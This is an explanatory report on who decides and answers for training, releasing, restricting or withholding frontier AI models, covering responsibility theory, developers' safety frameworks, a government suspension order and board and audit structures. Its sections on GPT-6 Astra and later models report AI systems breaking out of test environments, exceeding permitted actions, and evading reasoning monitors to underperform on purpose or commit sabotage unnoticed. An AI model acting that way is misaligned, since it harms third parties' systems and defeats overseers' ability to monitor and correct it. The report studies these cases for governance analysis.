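# Who is responsible for releasing and controlling powerful AI: company leaders, security chiefs and government officials

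## The decisions and the people who make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers are the companies that train such models and decide on their release. Adopters are the organisations that use AI systems in their own work (EU law calls them "deployers"). Researchers build the models and do most of the testing, but a developer's executives choose whether to release a model and to whom. A board of directors oversees the executives. The chief information security officer, or CISO, runs an organisation's security and has a large say in what an AI system can access. Government officials may test a model or demand information about it, and some laws let them order a company to restrict it.

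Releasing a model is one of at least six decisions made about it, over months or years and across several organisations. A developer first decides to train the model, which commits money and computing power before anyone knows exactly what it will be able to do. The next decision is often whether to deploy the model internally, where the developer's own staff use it in their work, sometimes long before the public hears of it. The developer also decides whether to make the model available, restrict it to some users, delay it or withhold it. An adopter then decides whether to use the model and, separately, which data and tools to connect to it. These are separate decisions because a model that can send payments carries very different risks from the same model used only to draft letters. When something fails, someone has to decide whether to switch the system off and whom to tell.

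| Decision | Usual decider | Usual advisers | Usual checkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train | Developer's chief executive and head of research | Safety researchers, finance staff | Board |
| Use internally | Research and engineering executives | Safety and security teams | CISO, internal auditors |
| Release | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety team, lawyers, outside testers | Board or board committee; in some places, officials |
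| Adopt | Business executive at the adopter | CISO, lawyers, purchasing staff | Risk staff, internal auditors |
| Grant access to data and tools | Executive who owns the system | CISO's team, owners of the data | Security monitoring staff, internal auditors |
| Respond to failure | Incident lead; chief executive if it is serious | Security staff, engineers, lawyers | Board, regulators |

Companies vary, and in a small one the same person may appear in all three columns. The last column deserves the closest attention, because a checker who finds a problem cannot always make anybody act on it. In *The AI control gap*, Vellante (2026) asks who decides that the evidence of a system's safety is sufficient. He points to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for outside assessment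 and for oversight by a committee of each company's board, but it creates no public authority that can compel access or impose penalties. Vellante is an industry analyst arguing for tougher regulation, and he relies heavily on the views of one software chief executive, but readers can accept his description of what the Accord lacks without sharing his politics.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

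Much confusion about who is responsible for AI arises because "responsible" has more than one meaning. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated the meanings with a story about a sea captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship with the people aboard. Karin Boxer discusses the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

The captain is responsible in four senses. His job was to keep the passengers and crew safe, and he had that responsibility before he did anything wrong. After the wreck, he has to explain what happened, and he gives a poor answer by blaming the winter storms. The courts find him guilty of criminal negligence and hold him liable for the loss of life and property. He is also morally to blame for the deaths, and would be even if no court had heard the case. Hart's own list of senses was a little different. It included causing something,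 which a storm can also do, and being of sound enough mind to answer for one's actions.

In Hart's story, one man bears all the responsibility. Suppose instead that the captain was sober and asleep, and the first mate hit rocks that weren't on the outdated charts the owners had supplied. The mate's job was to steer, but the captain must still answer for his ship, and the owners may have to pay. Much of the blame belongs to whoever ashore knew the charts were old and sent the ship out anyway. Responsibility for AI looks more like this second case. An engineer runs the tests, a vice-president approves the release, the company faces the lawsuit, and who is to blame depends on what each of them knew.

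### One name, and the risk that is left over

The usual remedy is to appoint an accountable owner, one named person who must answer for a decision or a system. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, recommends one for every AI tool and every use of it. The owner should understand the system's purpose and have the power to suspend it when it becomes unsafe. Vincze sells compliance services, so he has an interest in companies taking this advice, but practitioners in older fields have reached similar views. Drawing on discussions with people who manage risk in finance, FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, concluded that ownership belongs with the decision-makers closest to where a risk arises, with expert oversight from elsewhere in the firm. When firms divide ownership across teams and nobody has overall ownership, problems may persist or come back. These views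 are professional opinion, and nobody has measured the effect.

The person closest to a risk may also be too junior to refuse it. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* addresses this by calling for ownership of cyber risk by both executive and non-executive directors. That gives two owners where the rule specifies one, which is tolerable only if they have different jobs. Presumably the executive director would run security and the non-executive director would make the board pay attention to it.

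An owner mostly has to decide about residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. It is never zero, so someone with authority has to accept it or refuse it. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, makes this an explicit step for the most capable models. Signatories commit to set criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether a model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with its development, sale or use. The executive who supports and monitors risk management may not also run the business that produces the risk, such as research or product development. Someone else, for instance the head of internal audit, has to assure the board or another independent body that the whole process is adequate. This separation of roles is a version of risk management's three lines model,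 which divides work among those who run controls, those who oversee risk and internal auditors. The requirements are lighter for small and medium-sized companies.

Project managers record all this in a responsibility assignment chart, often called RACI after its four entries, which are responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. For example, an insurer might want an AI agent to read claims files and issue payments. The engineers who connect the agent are responsible for doing the work, and the head of claims is accountable for the result. The CISO and a privacy lawyer are consulted beforehand, and the call centre is informed in time to deal with puzzled customers. Each decision should have exactly one accountable person, because two people could each assume that the other was watching.

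The word "responsible" is misleading in the chart because it covers only the task, the first of the four meanings. The chart leaves out liability and blame. Being consulted also doesn't give the CISO a veto, so the head of claims can hear the CISO's objection and proceed anyway. An insurer might want that, or it might want the CISO to be able to stop the project, but it needs to choose, and an ordinary RACI chart has no column for recording the choice.

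### Many hands

Even with a well-kept chart, it may be unclear whom to hold responsible after a disaster. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by holding the person at the top responsible for everything, or by holding everyone responsible together. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He wanted to consider what each individual caused and whether they acted willingly, and then examine their excuses one by one.

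In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often ends there. Holding only the organisation responsible makes all its members equally guilty or equally excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson's solution is to describe the failure more narrowly. It may be possible to find the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling an oil well, even if no one can be identified as the cause of the environmental damage from a huge spill. He is also strict about ignorance as an excuse. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular crew would neglect a particular procedure, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions.

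Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately avoiding individual blame. One of its co-chairs said later that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks it spoiled the recommendations. If a report records only that agencies did not share information, nobody can tell whose job needs redesigning.

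Thompson admits that his method has a limit, because the harm can still be larger than all the blame combined after everyone has received their fair share. To deal with the remainder, he proposes appointing particular people to oversee how the organisation works and correct its defects, so that someone can be held to account next time. He notes the irony that a problem of too many hands ends up requiring more of them. Braham and van Hees (2009) doubt that the problem is this deep. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they argue that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are "too quick" and come mainly from the method philosophers have used. If they are right, the case for scrutinising individuals is stronger.

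### The responsibility gap

Thompson's officials had at least some control over what they did. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) considered a case in which, he thought, nobody has enough control to be held responsible. He starts from the view that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. For an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over both control of it and responsibility for it. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is solely to blame, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

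Suppose a lift learns the traffic patterns of its building, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting at great cost. No operator gave it a bad command. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own program since installation, so nobody could have predicted what it did. Better engineering would not remove such mistakes, because the lift learns by trial and error and has to make some errors to learn. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible. He expects this gap in responsibility to widen, because he does not expect society to give up such machines.

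Matthias's lift learns while in use, whereas developers do much of a frontier model's training before release and can test the result. That weakens the parallel somewhat. But Matthias also argued that people can't see what a neural network has learned by inspecting it, and have to infer it from how the network behaves in tests. Executives deciding whether to release a model are still largely in this position.

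Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) reply that there are several gaps, each corresponding to a different kind of responsibility and needing a different remedy. They reject both the view that the problem is false and the view that one new law or technical tool would solve it. They propose designing systems of people and machines so that the whole arrangement stays aligned with human reasons and capacities, which they call "meaningful human control". The sea captain helps to show why these distinctions matter. Even if nobody is morally to blame for what the lift did, somebody may still have had the task of watching it, and somebody may still have to explain to the executive what happened.

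Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is the main one for release decisions. An executive cannot foresee everything a model will do, but she can foresee that it will do some things nobody predicted, and she releases it anyway. By Thompson's standard, knowing the pattern is enough to hold her responsible. Matthias has a partial answer, which is that a good average record does not guarantee against a particular error, and there may have been no safer machine to sell. That might excuse a developer who tested thoroughly, gave clear warnings and had no better design available, but it is hard to see how it would excuse one who skipped the tests.

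### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that in highly automated systems, the nearest human operator sometimes takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. There had certainly been human error, as newspapers reported, but a pipe had also been clogging for weeks before the accident, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor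 running.

The crew of Air France Flight 447 were in a similar position thirty years later. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the automatic system returned control to the pilots amid a series of alarms, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. All 228 people on board died. American coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Elish adds that pilots who spend their flights monitoring an autopilot lose the skills they need when it disengages.

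Her third case involves AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and autonomous mode had disabled the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

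Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent or always blamed. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the story broke only after months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. Her work is also limited to public perception, mostly in the United States, and does not cover theories of legal liability. Still, the pattern she describes should worry any adopter that relies on an employee to approve an AI system's output as its safeguard. Vincze calls this arrangement "accountability theater" when the employee lacks the time, training or authority to disagree.

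### Four tests

In most of these cases, someone had the task but lacked something they needed to do it. That suggests four questions for any executive, security chief or official who is supposed to control a powerful AI system.

Responsibility depends partly on whether people had the relevant information, which the operators at Three Mile Island did not. It also has to depend on what a person could reasonably have found out, because otherwise executives could escape blame by deliberately not asking.

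Did the people involved have the authority to say no and have that decision followed? Thompson remarks that knowledge of a defect and the power to fix it may lie with different people. At an AI developer, for example, a safety researcher might have an alarming test result that the chief executive never sees.

Decision-makers need the means to use their authority, including time, staff and skill. The Air France pilots had full authority over their aircraft but too little practice flying it by hand. The EU code requires developers' managers to ensure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, which the AI Office also counts as a resource.

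The people making these decisions need enough independence to use their knowledge and staff. Guidelines on bank boards from the Bank for International Settlements define an independent director as one who has no management duties and is under no undue influence that would impede objective judgment. Few executives could meet that standard, and it would be odd to expect them to. But someone whose bonus depends on a launch date is badly placed to delay the launch, even if she is well informed and has a large team.

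A person who fails one of these tests has at least a partial excuse. Investigators can then ask the same four questions about whoever put that person in that position, for example by appointing a safety chief without the power to stop a release or by giving a reviewer a thousand AI outputs a day to check.

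## How a developer's executives decide to release, restrict or withhold a model

Executives at the leading developers make release decisions under a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds, to required safeguards. Each company writes its own framework, can change it, and mostly judges its own compliance.

### From the first test to the safeguards

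Staff begin by testing what the model can do in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. They try to bring out its full ability, since a poorly prompted model can fail a test it could have passed. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic methods for doing this, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought a serious underestimate of ability was unlikely. Testers usually can't block a release, but their choice of tests limits what everyone above them can know, so it matters who they are. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

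Someone then has to compare the results with the threshold. This takes judgment, because companies define thresholds in words but tests produce scores. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic rewrote its whole policy two weeks later and reworded this threshold again in April and July. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company concedes that the threshold has been hard to make measurable. A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about what the policy means.

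If the model has reached a threshold, staff have to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is released. A Critical model could create new ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI said when it introduced these levels that the group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections.

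### Who has the last word

The companies differ over what happens next. The table compares the roles in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, with those in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report by internal experts, every three to six months |
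| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Internal critics and, usually, trusted outsiders |
| Decision | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Board's part | Oversight by its Safety and Security Committee | Notice after the decision; explicit approval if the case relies heavily on comparison with competitors |

OpenAI's executives can overrule their advisers' objections. The only body above the executives in this process is the board's Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, which oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). A board can also direct or replace its chief executive, but that is a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research into internal use and another before public release. OpenAI wrote that the advisory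 group and the committee "may" review and oversee these decisions, which leaves it unclear how often they do.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The officer has to approve relevant deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't say what happens if the two disagree, so it is unclear whether the officer can block a release. A member of staff would need unusual courage to hold out alone. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a regular schedule rather than with every model, so a release doesn't have to wait for one. However, it promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

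The policy also gives Anthropic's staff a part in checking the decision. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member. Employees can't stop a release, but many of them know the evidence and could criticize the decision, so the two decision-makers would find it difficult to claim later that nobody had told them of the risks.

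Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024 and lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body has to approve a documented safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On paper, this gives the body more power than OpenAI's advisers have. But a critique called *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new governance section as "thin" and the framework as still dependent on internal judgment. If the members of the governance body also run the business, requiring their approval won't add much independence.

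### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the fullest public example of such a decision. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of striking test results, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also does so if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

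While the evidence was still unclear, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test it. A threshold ought to work this way in such cases, because a company that insisted on proof first would have its weakest controls when uncertainty was greatest.

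On 18 August OpenAI went further, disclosing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI acted partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

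The new controls gave on-call staff the power to stop work. When automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page employees from the safety, security and research teams. If these employees can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if it is a training run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Executives still had to weigh the evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

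By 1 September the company had more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. It also built an attack that took over the host computer when a hardened browser opened a file. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models to reach that level.

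The company then had to show that Astra's safeguards were sufficient against two dangers. The more obvious was that criminals would use the model. In tests with prompts meant to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI has further defences, including software that screens for misuse.

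The other danger was that Astra would attack something without anyone asking it to. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left them opportunities to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests and decided what counted as passing.

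OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was in one respect harder to supervise than its predecessor. One of OpenAI's safeguards is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI said that these failures came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. That is a reasonable argument for accepting the remaining risk, but a safeguard that works only when the model isn't trying to defeat it gives little protection in the worst case.

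In these four announcements from August and September, OpenAI did not say who accepted that risk. It wrote "we" throughout, named no executive who approved the release, and did not report what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended. The process may have been excellent, but outsiders can't tell from these accounts who was accountable or whether anyone objected. OpenAI also planned to publish the detailed test results at launch in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. Anyone outside the company who relied on it would have had no chance to challenge the evidence before the release.

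On 18 August OpenAI said that it needed an approach extending beyond its current Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting its rules. Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient under the framework it was replacing, though it had added stricter controls in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In its November account, OpenAI includes safety cases among its new processes and retains the advisory group and the board committee.

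### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had abandoned a planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. In November OpenAI cited it as an example of a model held back to allow more time to meet the company's safety standards.

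Restricting a model can be an alternative to withholding it when the main worry is what an untrustworthy customer might do. That was the main worry with Astra, so OpenAI could release it while limiting its hacking abilities to trusted customers. Choosing customers carefully helps much less when a model exceeds its own permissions. An honest security firm could give GPT-6.1 Astra a legitimate task and still find that the model had broken into somebody else's system.

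The delay was short by the standards of most industries. By late November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer that withholds one version can correct the fault and sell the next, so it loses less business than the word "shelved" suggests. The loss may also be smaller than executives fear, which is a reason to withhold models more often.

### Who gets a dangerous capability first

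Restricting a model to selected users is called staged access. A small group of testers got Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, with wider access for defensive work to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic had made a similar choice with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected defenders. The reasoning is that people can use a model that finds flaws either to repair them or to exploit them. If defenders get the model first, they can repair some of the flaws before attackers have anything as good.

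An executive who approves such a plan is deciding which organisations will be safer for a few months. A large software company on the list can search its own products, while a small hospital off the list depends on its suppliers to search theirs. The developer also decides who counts as a defender. In 2024 Anthropic planned to judge partners on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their purpose was, and to let this vetting compensate for looser technical restrictions. Both qualities are hard to measure, and a developer has a financial incentive to judge its biggest customers trustworthy.

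The head start is also worth little if defenders can't use it. A capable model finds a flaw in hours or days, but repairing it on thousands of old machines can take much longer, and rivals may release something similar in the meantime. The restrictions also affect legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop their work, including tasks unrelated to security. Staged access still seems better than giving everyone the full capability at once. But it needs a date or a condition for the next stage, because limiting access to a few firms is hard to justify once the flaws they found have been repaired.

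A partner with its own copy of a model can also bypass the developer's release plan. Before GPT-4's public launch in 2023, Microsoft tested an early version in India without the approval of the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Anthropic's policy now requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its safety rules. This review can catch a bad agreement, but it wouldn't by itself stop a partner from breaking the agreement. For that, the developer would need technical control over the partner's copy or a penalty large enough to deter a breach.

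### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Executives can also lose control of a release after they have approved it. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. A few days later, on 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter cited national security authorities and directed Anthropic under export control rules to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

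CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for all its customers, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says it had to do so to ensure compliance. Presumably it had no quick way to establish each user's nationality, so its executives turned the government's restriction into a full withdrawal. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem.

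The letter gave no specific details of the problem, but Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, said these safeguards were meant to limit tasks such as finding software flaws. It said Anthropic considered the issue narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's view. The firm called the directive the first known use of US export controls of its kind.

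On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, in a message that Willison (2026) reproduces. The order had lasted 18 days. Customers began to regain access on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

It is hard to tell from this whether the government was right. If officials knew of a serious weakness, they had good reason to act quickly and to keep the details out of a letter that might leak. But the executives had to comply with a judgment they could not examine, and customers lost a product without learning how dangerous it was. Developers should prepare for a partial shutdown before launch, so that an order to exclude some users doesn't force them to exclude everyone.

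### Anthropic's pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, contained a stronger promise than any the company makes now. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. It may have been less absolute in practice than it sounded, because by May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided that if required safeguards were not ready, the company would use other means to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" until they were.

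On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. In the current version, it attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

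Anthropic kept some conditional commitments to delay. One applies if the company has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Another commitment applies if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

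The phrase "highly capable" narrows these commitments, because Anthropic applies it only to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees AI progressing at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic has not committed to a delay for models below that threshold. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it says it would strongly consider doing so.

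When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

Much of Anthropic's argument is sensible. A pause that just hands the lead to a careless rival could do more harm than good, and a company that expects to break a promise under pressure should say so beforehand. But every developer can make the same argument. If each believes the others will carry on, none will stop, though all of them may be sincere. Each company also estimates its own lead, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply.

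OpenAI's pause in August is some evidence that a developer can stop on its own. But it lasted two weeks and followed an embarrassing break-in, so we can't infer much from it about whether a company would stop for a year while its competitors caught up.

Anthropic's new policy has one sensible condition. If comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, have to approve the Risk Report. A release justified by this argument, the most convenient one, therefore needs more approvals than an ordinary release. Unfortunately, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people approving an ordinary report, also makes the judgment calls about how the policy applies, presumably including whether the comparison played a major role.

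### Revenue and risk in the same hands

The main objection to these arrangements is that the executives who accept the residual risk are also responsible for revenue. The EU's code of practice is meant to separate the executive who monitors risk from the business that produces it, but the chief executive is still responsible for both. Commercial pressure is unlikely to ease. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, as Mowshowitz noted, so its executives must now also satisfy stock market investors.

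There are still reasons to leave the decision with executives. A chief executive can find the money for better safeguards and make the whole company wait for them, which a safety officer usually can't. An officer whose only job was to prevent disasters might refuse too often, since nobody would blame her if defenders missed flaws that the model would have helped them find. Executives sometimes choose safety over speed. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra soon afterwards.

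But those delays were the company's own choice, and executives who are free to delay a model are equally free not to.

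## Boards, internal audit and outside auditors

Banks and drug companies also have executives who earn money by taking risks. Companies like these usually employ other people to check the executives, and some of those people report to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, describes this arrangement in its three lines model, last revised in 2020.

### The three lines model

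Operating staff form the first line. They run the business and manage its risks, and at an AI developer they would include the researchers who test models and the engineers who build safeguards. Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They advise and monitor the operating staff, and object when necessary. Both groups answer to management. Internal auditors, the third line, examine whether everyone else's risk work is effective and report to the board, usually through a committee of directors.

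Suppose a developer's policy requires testers to give a model several attempts at each dangerous task. A tester allows only one attempt at each, and a risk manager objects. Six months later, an internal auditor reviews the files on the last ten models and finds that risk managers objected to four of the evaluations and that the research team went ahead regardless in three. The auditor reports this to the directors. Because the auditor looked beyond the one bad test the risk manager saw, the directors learn that objections usually fail to stop the research team. The chief executive might not have told them this, and might not have known it.

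Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that developers adopt the three lines of defense model. He argued that it would assign each risk to somebody and so expose the risks that nobody was covering. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, so a board may get a false picture of the risk even if every executive is honest. Internal auditors could correct that picture and identify practices that exist only on paper. Employees could also bring them complaints they would hesitate to take to a manager. Schuett conceded that this might not be enough, but he thought developers should copy what other industries already do before inventing something new.

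He is probably right that it is a cheap first step, but internal auditors at a developer would find it unusually hard to judge the quality of some tests. They can easily establish whether a team ran a test and whether anybody signed the form. But very few people can tell whether a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons was a good one, and many of them already work for developers, perhaps alongside the people whose work they would be auditing.

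Banks also show how the model can fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that the three lines had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) measured that status in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored just over 70 large US bank holding companies on measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to rare, very large losses, and better share performance during it. From 1995 to 2010, a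 higher score in one year was also associated with less exposure to such losses in the next.

The study is observational, and a bank's caution may lead it both to pay its risk officer well and to lend carefully, in which case raising her salary would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to reduce this problem but could not remove it. Researchers can also examine decades of banks' loan losses and share prices, but nothing comparable exists for catastrophes caused by AI. Even so, a board could learn something by comparing its head of safety's pay and rank with those of the head of product.

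### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence closely resembles the three lines model. In it, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length. The table matches each layer with its nearest equivalent and with the dates the companies accepted at a meeting with officials on 3 December.

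| Layer of the Accord | Nearest equivalent | What the companies accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment | Operating staff, with some of the work of risk staff | Minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027; a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Risk staff or internal auditors | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
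| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside assurance, beyond the three lines | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | The board | An "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The internal controls cover a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The Accord specifically mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this wording followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had reached beyond their test environments.

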